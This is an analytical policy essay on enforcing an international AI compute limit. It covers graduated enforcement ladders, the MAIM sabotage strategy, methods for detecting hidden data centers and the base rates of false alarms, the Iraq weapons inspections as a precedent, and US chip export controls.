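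Investigations and inspections also affect the calculation by adding evidence. Because H is an expected harm, an enforcer that is only half sure a building hides a forbidden training run has to halve the figure, and proof restores it in full. A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence, because a state may have other secrets to protect. As MIRI pointed out, a state also can't be confident beforehand how effective the milder measures will be, so it has to try them to learn whether it needs anything stronger.

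Allies reduce K because they can share the cost of lost trade and refuse to join the target's retaliation. A sanctions campaign or a vote in a treaty council gives them a reason to take sides before anyone asks them to support an attack. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that institutions might influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Both could apply here. A government that takes its case to a council accepts delay and scrutiny, which suggests that it considers the matter serious. A council that has ruled against a violator will find it awkward to do nothing when the violation continues. But each member of a coalition can also slow the response.

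Trying peaceful alternatives first makes force easier to justify, both legally and to the enforcer's own public. The enforcer also has less reason to attack while a less drastic measure might still succeed.

Finally, each step gives the target an opportunity to back down before the next one. This works only if complying ends the punishment. Suppose a violator expects an 80 percent chance of attack if it continues and a 50 percent chance even if it stops. Stopping then lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points, and the first condition becomes 0.3 × C > G. The conditions for stopping in the MIRI draft therefore support the threat as well as limit it.

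### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. An illegal AI project would do an enforcing state 100 units of harm. A strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project, but would do the enforcer 80 units of harm through retaliation, lost trade and damaged alliances. The strike would avert 60 units of harm on average, which is less than the 80 it would cause, so a violator that knows these figures can ignore the threat.

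Suppose the enforcer starts instead with inspections, sanctions and a diplomatic campaign. These produce proof of the violation and bring in allies, which reduces the enforcer's loss from a strike to 50. The chance of success is still 0.6, but the expected gain of 60 now exceeds the loss. The strike is worth carrying out, so the threat has become believable even though the enforcer's weapons have not improved.

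However, the violator has had the same months to prepare, and may have protected its buildings and spread its equipment over more sites. If that lowers the chance of success to 0.4, a strike averts only 40 units of harm while the enforcer loses 50 by carrying it out, and the threat is once again not credible. The threat is credible only while the chance of success stays above 0.5. That period may last for months against a secret construction project, but a short training run could be over before the period begins.

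Suppose in this example that sanctions alone have a 0.3 chance of stopping the project at negligible cost. A strike used instead of sanctions would then raise the chance of success by only 0.3 and avert 30 more units of harm. If sanctions visibly fail, a strike would avert the full 60 units. The failure of sanctions therefore makes the threat of force more believable, even if it does nothing to reduce the cost of a strike.

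In the second variation, the enforcer's leaders publicly promise to strike and would lose 25 units of reputation by backing down. They would still lose the original 80 units by striking, but they would avoid the reputational loss, so the net loss is 55, less than the 60 units of harm the strike averts. The promise makes the threat believable at once, as in Fearon's tied hands, but if the threat fails to deter, the leaders will strike even though the 80-unit loss exceeds the harm averted.

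### Would a rival really carry out sabotage?

Because MAIM skips sanctions, its supporters have to show that states would attack with less preparation than the MIRI draft allows. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think states often wouldn't. In their example, China wants to stop an American project. Because the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, even a cyberattack on a data center could lead to nuclear war, and a missile attack would be more dangerous. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. Washington could push them toward that decision by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centers and keeping rivals uncertain about where and when to strike.

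Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with seven conditions that they believe made nuclear deterrence stable. They find four missing: clear red lines, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful because a victim of an AI-assisted attack might lose its ability to respond, sabotage might fail, and a state might lose control of its own AI.

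Hendrycks and Khoja reject this standard. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas in MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. States can do this without weapons that survive a first strike, and the possibility of sabotage can worry a developer even if it never learns who is responsible. This answers those two points well, although the target learns nothing about a particular rival's resolve from anonymous sabotage. The argument is weaker on the fear of retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to strike back when the United States bombed it. K would be far higher for an attack on the United States or China.

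Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, questioned whether sabotage would succeed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their point that, short of using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, consider AI projects very exposed. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

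The two sides seem to have different tasks in mind. A state might well be able to cripple the leading project at its main site, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but be unable to stop the work at other sites. MIRI saw something similar in two tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in an AI crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stop development. The sample was small, and players may take losses more lightly than a real government would.

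Current norms also work against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat AI training as normal and would treat a missile attack on a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right over the long run. But if norms change slowly, a state might have to decide whether to attack before others saw the attack as legitimate. It would then need the allies and the public record that earlier steps can provide.

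### A chain of three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later split the prediction behind MAIM into three premises and estimated the probability of each. He assumed that the United States leads and that China wants to stop it.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
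| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These probabilities are one analyst's judgments. If each were ten percentage points higher, the combined probability would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Delaney is also unsure whether the premises are independent. China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce American response, and the United States may never race openly if it expects to give way in the end. A threat could then succeed without any attack taking place, an outcome that the second premise doesn't include.

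Graduated steps matter mainly for the last two premises. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show what it would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. They might also convince Washington that China was serious. China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so another statement would be less convincing than a step that had consequences for Beijing itself. The United States could still misread the signal, or hawks in Washington could argue that any concession would look weak.

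China might instead follow closely behind, either by stealing the leading American model or by hoping that progress would be slow enough for it to catch up. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that theft itself could count as a maiming attack, because the threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. Theft is cheaper than sabotage and less likely to start a war, but it would not help enforce a compute limit, since it leaves two states with the dangerous model instead of one.

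Even if Delaney's estimate is right, a one-in-four chance of a delay of six months or more is little protection for anyone who thinks superintelligence would be catastrophic. The estimate is for rivals acting without a treaty. Agreed limits and inspections could raise the chance, but judging by Delaney's figures, states shouldn't count on sabotage without them.

### Would a credible threat be enough?

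A violator may believe a threat completely and carry on anyway. Rehman and colleagues argued that halting an AI program is about as bad for a state as having it attacked, because the state loses the program either way. If it continues, it at least keeps a chance of success.

Suppose, for example, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a racing state and the project costs 10, for a net gain of 90. Successful sabotage takes away only the 100. By the first condition, p × 100 has to exceed 90, so the state will stop only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of succeeding. If the attacker also did 50 units of damage to other things the state valued, p × 150 would have to exceed 90, and a chance above 60 percent would be enough.

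MIRI describes the same choice as one between denial and punishment. Denial means threatening to make the project fail, and punishment means threatening to make the violator regret it even if it succeeds. Strategists generally consider denial more stable, but failure has to be nearly certain to deter a highly motivated state. Since MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays, it concludes that MAIM would need to threaten targets beyond AI. This would strengthen the threat but also widen the conflict. MIRI adds that risk-averse leaders might abandon a project that was likely to fail even if the average payoff favored continuing, so the 90 percent in the example may be higher than necessary.

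The "jackpot jinx" argument models the AI race as a game in which each state can develop AI cautiously, race for superintelligence or attack its rival. Under nuclear deterrence, two states that refrain from attacking are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. In the extreme case where superintelligence might bring an unlimited payoff, racing always looks better than caution, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

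The conclusion depends heavily on the unlimited payoff. Nothing finite can outweigh an infinite prize, so the argument would imply that no threat could deter the racer, not even nuclear war. The same game also allows for superintelligence killing everyone, and if that loss is infinite too, the expected value of racing is undefined. The argument still identifies a real difficulty when the prize is very large but finite. The rival's fear of the outcome raises H and makes it more willing to attack, while the racer's hope raises G and makes it less willing to stop. Higher stakes therefore make the threat more believable but compliance less likely, which can lead to war even if neither side misunderstands the other.

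Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that insists on racing has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If its rivals threaten sabotage mainly over the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, the state has some reason to choose safer ones. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences once it understood how strongly others would respond.

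This is a weaker claim than deterrence, but the extra time could still be valuable if states used it to negotiate. The difficulty for a graduated strategy is that the protection that drains the violator's budget also makes a later attack less likely to succeed, which is how the threat became empty in the example above. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such hardening as grounds for "sober next steps", but by then those steps might be more justified and less likely to work.

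### Escalation by mutual fear

Rehman and colleagues also worried that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity and neither could be sure when the decisive moment had come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

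Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two players' fears of attack can reinforce each other even when both are rational. One state might attack because it fears an attack, and the other, knowing this, has more reason to attack first. A small initial probability of war could then multiply. The same process could occur with graduated steps. A target that suffers minor sabotage meant as a warning also learns that worse may follow. It could respond by negotiating, but it could also speed up its project or strike the enforcer's own data centers before the next step.

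Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed ladders and inspections would reduce these dangers. They also object to Rehman and colleagues' description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see sabotage as self-defense against a coercive bid for total dominance. They think states would have little reason to accept verification unless the alternative were worse. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs transparency to know when to carry out its threat, yet the threat is supposed to secure that transparency. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to the suspected project, but that would look like blackmail.

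Mazarr would rather make AI projects hard to attack. His proposed "Resilient Equilibrium" includes a formal promise not to strike the other side's AI, along with better intelligence, continued investment and broad preparation against AI-related harm. Each country would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and keep the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems and the industry behind them more resilient, without holding back American progress.

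These proposals recommend almost the opposite of MAIM. Their supporters want q to be low on both sides so that nobody has a reason to attack, while MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race. The choice depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a thousand small advances, uneven across fields, with no moment when one country could disarm another. If he is right, a promise of restraint and good defenses may be safer than a standing threat of sabotage. If a lead could suddenly become decisive, or if the main danger is that developers lose control, resilient data centers would protect the projects that a compute limit is supposed to stop. Mazarr doesn't intend anyone to enforce such a limit by force, and no one could under his plan.

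### Whether heavy enforcement is needed at all

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that states might keep an agreement not to build superintelligence even with little enforcement. They assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority and that governments are rational and want above all to survive. If so, they argue, a race is likely to provoke an attack by rivals and raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Even a successful project could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

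Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both states do best if both hold back, but each would rather race than hold back alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better when t is above one ninth, so with these payoffs a state needs only about 11 percent confidence that its rival will do the same, and even quite poor verification could be enough.

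The result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer joint restraint. A study described in a RAND newsletter found that the real race could be a prisoner's dilemma, though the two governments might also conclude that the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of coming first. Which game they are in depends on what their leaders believe. A president who is confident of controlling superintelligence will value getting it alone much more than a president who expects to lose control.

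Another example from *The Manhattan Trap* requires far more trust. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. Given these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would refrain. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and domestic tyranny to the 10 percent, which lowers the confidence required, but it would remain well above 11 percent unless those risks were very large.

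They question Yudkowsky's readiness to bomb data centers, arguing that leaders who understood the danger would already be afraid to race and that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". This would make a formal ladder less necessary, but the threat would remain, because leaders would still hold back partly out of an expectation that others would attack, and they might have to guess what would provoke an attack. The argument also doesn't cover a company that ignores its own government, or a leader who thinks the warnings are exaggerated. For a state that does share the fear, modest steps such as inspections might be enough, because it would mainly want reassurance that its rival was holding back too.

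## When a suspicion justifies a response

The first signs that someone has broken a compute limit will usually be indirect, such as a missing shipment of chips or a building that uses more electricity than expected. A state that has to judge such signs may punish someone who has done nothing wrong (a false positive) or overlook a real violation (a false negative).

### Where the evidence comes from

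Investigators can start with sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory onward instead of hunting for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas a covert project could hide its buildings or split one training run among many small sites.

The existing records have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Some of those were probably smuggled, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.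 Ownership records also don't show what a chip is doing. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it, because companies sometimes rent computing power in secret.

Satellites are good at spotting large data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling equipment that look too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They also can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner works hard to conceal them.

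Electricity meters can pick up much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. The chips also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, which helped it cut theft, mostly by illegal cannabis growers, by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that a typical theft drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

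A careful violator would put the cluster behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites where a 16-chip cluster would increase the load by no more than a fifth. The method also needs the local utility to report its data honestly, so it suits a government policing its own territory much better than one spying on a rival.

Even a confirmed data center may be legal. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, when they had to distinguish a prohibited Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which describes the case, argues that AI has no comparable test for dangerous systems. Parshall thinks the way a site's power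 use varies over time can distinguish training from the everyday running of finished models, but Scher and Thiergart expect such readings to be unreliable against a state trying to disguise its work.

Informants can reveal what instruments miss. A hidden project needs electricians and technicians as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. Under the MIRI draft, member states would offer informants and their families asylum and void any contract that forbids them to report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programs could work even if a project trained its model across many small clusters, which would be hard for inspectors to find. Informants can be mistaken or lie, so investigators would still want a site visit.

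### From complaint to inspection

Articles X and XI of the draft set out how this evidence becomes a formal finding. A state that suspects another member of a violation notifies that member and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the same reply, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI.

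An accuser that isn't satisfied with the explanation can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. It can apparently ask for one immediately if it already has credible information. Once the Council agrees, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. No member has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year.

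The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also takes as a model for AI. But the Council decides by consensus, so either founding member, the United States or China, can block an inspection of itself. The accuser could still rely on its own spies and satellites, and Article XII would let it use force unilaterally if it had "credible evidence". The draft never defines that phrase, and it is almost the same as the "credible information" required for an inspection. A founding member could therefore find it easier to justify attacking the other than to get an inspection approved. The 15-seat council in the other version of the treaty would largely remove this problem, because a majority could order the inspection.

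Twenty visits a year would be far too few if inspectors chose sites at random. Parshall calculates how many random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network within two years, assuming inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit one.

| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Random visits needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | About 1,300 | About 270 |
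| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. By the same method, a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need two sites, and finding one of them would take about 90,000 visits a year. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 a year. Domestic authorities might manage visits on that scale for the larger runs. The 20 international inspections make sense only for checking places that other evidence already points to.

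States have negotiated over such numbers before. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley writes that each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left underground tests legal.

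Moscow had a reason to want fewer visits, since inspectors can also be spies. Daley expects the same conflict over AI. An inspector who learns enough to rule out an illegal training run may also learn how a laboratory trains its best models. If the host hides those details, some doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country can use it to demand more access. Better tools for analyzing the data don't resolve the conflict, because they reveal more secrets as well as more violations. Daley is discussing a milder arrangement, in which the two countries would only warn each other of large runs. The conflict would be sharper under a ban backed by force, because the other side could use a list of data centers to choose targets.

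### How often an alarm is false

Suppose 2 percent of the sites an agency monitors are breaking the rules. The agency's test detects 90 percent of violators but also flags 5 percent of innocent sites. These numbers are illustrative, though *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites 90 percent as the target nuclear safeguards use for detecting significant diversions of material.

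Out of 1,000 sites, 20 are violators. The test catches 18 of them and raises false alarms at 49 of the 980 innocent sites. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, so a site that triggers the test has a 27 percent chance of being in violation. Most alarms are false because innocent sites far outnumber violators, even though the test flags 90 percent of violators and only 5 percent of innocent sites.

Now suppose the agency applies a second, independent test with the same error rates to those 67 sites. It raises an alarm at about 16 of the 18 violators and at two or three of the 49 innocent sites, so a site with two alarms has an 87 percent chance of being guilty. A third alarm would raise that to 99 percent. But each test misses a tenth of the violators, so more of them escape as the agency requires more alarms. Only 81 percent of violators would trigger two alarms in a row, and 73 percent would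 trigger three.

The improvement depends on the tests being independent. A satellite that picks up heat and a meter that records electricity both measure energy use, and an aluminum smelter or cryptocurrency mine could trigger both. If half of the innocent sites that triggered the first test also triggered the second, two alarms would mean only a 40 percent chance of a violation. A purchase record or an informant would add more information than another heat reading.

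The problem is much worse when violations are rare. Parshall's hidden network of about 130 clusters could be spread among 235,000 possible hosts. The same test would correctly flag about 118 of the clusters but also more than 11,700 innocent businesses, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

### How sure each response requires

An alarm that justifies a visit may not justify an attack. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real violation, W the harm of taking the same action against someone innocent, and P the probability that the accused is guilty. Acting is then better than waiting if

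P > W / (W + B)

The table applies this condition to three responses. The units are invented, and B counts only what a response adds to the milder ones.

| Response | W | B | Probability needed | Evidence that would be enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 10 | 9% | One alarm (27%) |
| Sanctions | 10 | 10 | 50% | Two alarms (87%) |
| Air strike | 200 | 20 | 91% | Three alarms (99%) |

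After two alarms, 13 of every hundred targets would be innocent. That might be tolerable for sanctions, because a government can lift them and apologize, but it can't undo a strike.

The exact percentages matter less than how much they depend on the stakes. Someone who believes that an illegal project could lead to human extinction will set B for the strike far above 20. If B is 2,000, the required probability falls to 9 percent, and a single alarm would justify bombing a site that is probably innocent. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, because its supporters believe the stakes are that high. They could answer that one run slightly above 10^24 FLOP is very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, so stopping it is worth only a small fraction of what preventing the harm they fear would be worth. An inspection would also usually remove most of the doubt while doing little harm, so this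 answer works as long as there is time for one.

The draft treats a declared data center differently if inspectors can't establish what its chips are doing. The owner has to switch the chips off until inspectors can, even if nobody has proved a violation. This is a sensible rule for doubtful cases, since the owner loses some working time but keeps the chips. It can't help with undeclared sites or with governments that refuse to obey.

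Detection also has to be likely enough to discourage cheating. Parshall uses a formula from the literature on inspections, in which a rational violator cheats if its chance of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If the violator values success at 19 times the penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 95 percent to deter it. A state that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance might well value success that highly.

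### The violator's head start

The earlier times for crossing the 10^24 FLOP limit are based on fast 8-bit arithmetic at half of a chip's top speed. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a violator might achieve 40 percent of that, so crossing the limit would take about two and a half times as long. The table gives both estimates.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What the enforcers could finish in that time |
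|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 to 7 hours | Nothing in the draft's procedure |
| 10,000 | 28 to 69 hours | Perhaps an inspection, if the Council agreed at once |
| 1,000 | 12 to 29 days | An explanation and an inspection |
| 100 | 17 to 41 weeks | A Council ruling and the first sanctions |
| 16 | 2 to 5 years | Most of the ladder |

These times run from the start of training, and the enforcers may not notice anything until much later. A ladder that begins with the first suspicion of a run and takes each step in turn would be too slow for any cluster of 10,000 chips or more. Those are also the clusters that satellites can find. Buying the chips and putting up a building takes months, so enforcers could begin the ladder during construction. They would have to accept weaker evidence of intent, since training wouldn't have started.

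The smallest clusters are hard to find but leave years for an orderly response. Clusters of about 1,000 chips may be the worst case, because they are small enough to avoid detection by satellite but can still cross the threshold within a month. An enforcer that suspects one would do better to take the mild steps together, asking for an explanation, an inspection and a temporary shutdown on the same day, and could prepare sanctions while it waited. Going straight to force would save time but would mean attacking while the chance of a false alarm was still high.

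Even if a run crosses the limit, enforcers could still stop one ten times larger, which would take between four and ten months on 1,000 chips.

### Drawing a line that others can see

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends even more on timely evidence, because a state would have to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers gives an example of how that judgment might go wrong. China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for racing ahead and starts a conflict by sabotaging China's work. In the opposite case, American spies count the chips correctly but miss a new kind of model that uses them much more efficiently.

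Counting chips and data centers may be a poor way to measure progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model built with much less hardware than American rivals used. Progress could also come suddenly, faster than spies can report it, and at any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying might alarm the rival, since an agent sent to monitor a project can also steal from it. A state that knew its information was poor might attack early because it judged waiting to be more dangerous.

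A clear red line, meaning an act that a state has said will bring a response, would reduce the guesswork. *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives only its author's views, sets three conditions for a useful one: nobody can reach the forbidden outcome without crossing it, others can tell when someone has crossed it, and the state can explain it clearly. The essay argues that fully automated AI research, which supporters of MAIM have suggested as a red line, meets these conditions poorly. Developers hand over research to AI gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

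Moving the line back to particular abilities, such as skill at AI research, doesn't help much. A model that improves at ordinary programming will probably improve at AI research too, and its own developers can't predict by how much. They may also make it considerably more capable after its main training. The essay therefore proposes drawing the line earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Outsiders can see these, though countries would have to give up some harmless uses of AI.

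A limit of 10^24 FLOP is easy to state. A government could argue for years about whether a system counts as "superintelligence", but there is less room to argue about a number. The limit does worse on the first condition, because better algorithms could let someone build a dangerous model without reaching it. Outsiders also can't observe FLOP directly and have to estimate them from the chips, time and electricity used. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it. They would then have only the facts to argue about, though a dispute over the facts could still lead to war.

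### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The weapons inspections in Iraq produced errors in both directions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly checked the material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. Western intelligence agencies also underestimated the program.

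After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied, and left the nuclear work to the IAEA. The inspectors now had the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed trucks rushing enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. UNSCOM later learned from trade records that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons program in 1995, and disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected that August. Import records and a well-placed informant would be just as useful for finding hidden chips.

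But in 1991 Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping proper records, so it couldn't prove its later claim that they were gone. It also obstructed inspectors, partly because it suspected them of spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Scher and colleagues cite this episode as a precedent for Protective Actions, but their account ends in December 1998.

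For the next four years, no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq, and foreign governments relied on assumptions about its weapons. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Their evidence included aluminum tubes that most of the agencies believed were for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for rockets. It also included a defector's description of mobile germ laboratories, which he had made up.

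Iraq let inspectors back in that November under threat of invasion. They made more than 700 visits in less than four months and found no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

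The illustrative test from earlier shows how this can happen. An analyst who starts out 80 percent sure of guilt will be 99 percent sure after a single alarm. Several pieces of weak evidence can then seem to confirm one another because the analyst reads each one expecting guilt. By the same arithmetic, if an inspection that had a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation finds none, the analyst's estimate should fall from 80 percent to about 30. Washington gave the new inspections in Iraq much less weight than that. It had some reason to, because Iraq had fooled inspectors before, but it also declined to give the inspectors the extra months they asked for.

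Article XII might not have prevented this mistake. Many American officials sincerely believed they had credible evidence, and the draft's list of things to try before using force includes sanctions and visa bans but not an inspection. A rule that a state must let any inspection under way finish first, unless the host obstructs it, would have applied directly to March 2003. Such a rule would be harder to follow with a data center that could finish its work before the inspectors finished theirs.

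## Export controls and cutting off chip supply

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a license. A government that suspects a violation but can't prove it needs a response it can undo. Denying a license for chips is one, because the government can still grant it if the suspicion proves wrong. The United States has used export controls to slow China's AI industry since 2022, so this step has a longer record in AI than any other on the ladder.

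### How the controls work

The American rules start with a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, gives each chip a score called total processing performance. The score is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Any data center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

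Chip designers work around fixed thresholds. The first version of the rules also included a test of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections. BIS dropped that test in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scores under 2,400.

A chip above the threshold can still go to China if BIS grants a license, so the agency's review policy matters as much as the threshold. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for the H200, which scores the same as the H100, and began reviewing them case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The seller has to identify the buyer's own customers, including any who will use the chips remotely. The chips must also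 pass through an American laboratory for testing, which lets the government charge a 25 percent import tariff. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Entity List applies to named companies, wherever they are. In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with several affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), anyone sending these companies items covered by American export rules now needs a license, which officials will refuse by default. The officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. This low standard of proof makes the list useful against suspected companies, but they can get around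 it by trading through a new company. In September 2025, Commerce extended the list to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, then agreed about a month later to suspend the extension as part of a trade truce with China.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that never enter the United States. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American software or machines, the factory needs an American license to sell it to a restricted buyer. The United States government used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei about four months later. The rule depends on the factory knowing its customer. In 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another company were inside Huawei's AI processors. BIS has since told factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under the controls,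 and the November 2026 rule gives designers from certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

End-use checks are visits by officials to see whether a buyer still has the chips and uses them as promised. Tang and Tran expect these checks to be weak inside China. A buyer can move chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and the line between civilian and military work is often unclear. American officials also need Beijing's cooperation to visit.

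Controls on chipmaking machines affect which chips a country can make in the future. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted some older equipment. These measures have raised China's costs but haven't stopped it from making advanced chips. Wilse-Samson recounts in *Chapter 4* that Huawei surprised analysts in August 2023 with a phone whose chip the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older machines, reportedly with a low share of usable chips.

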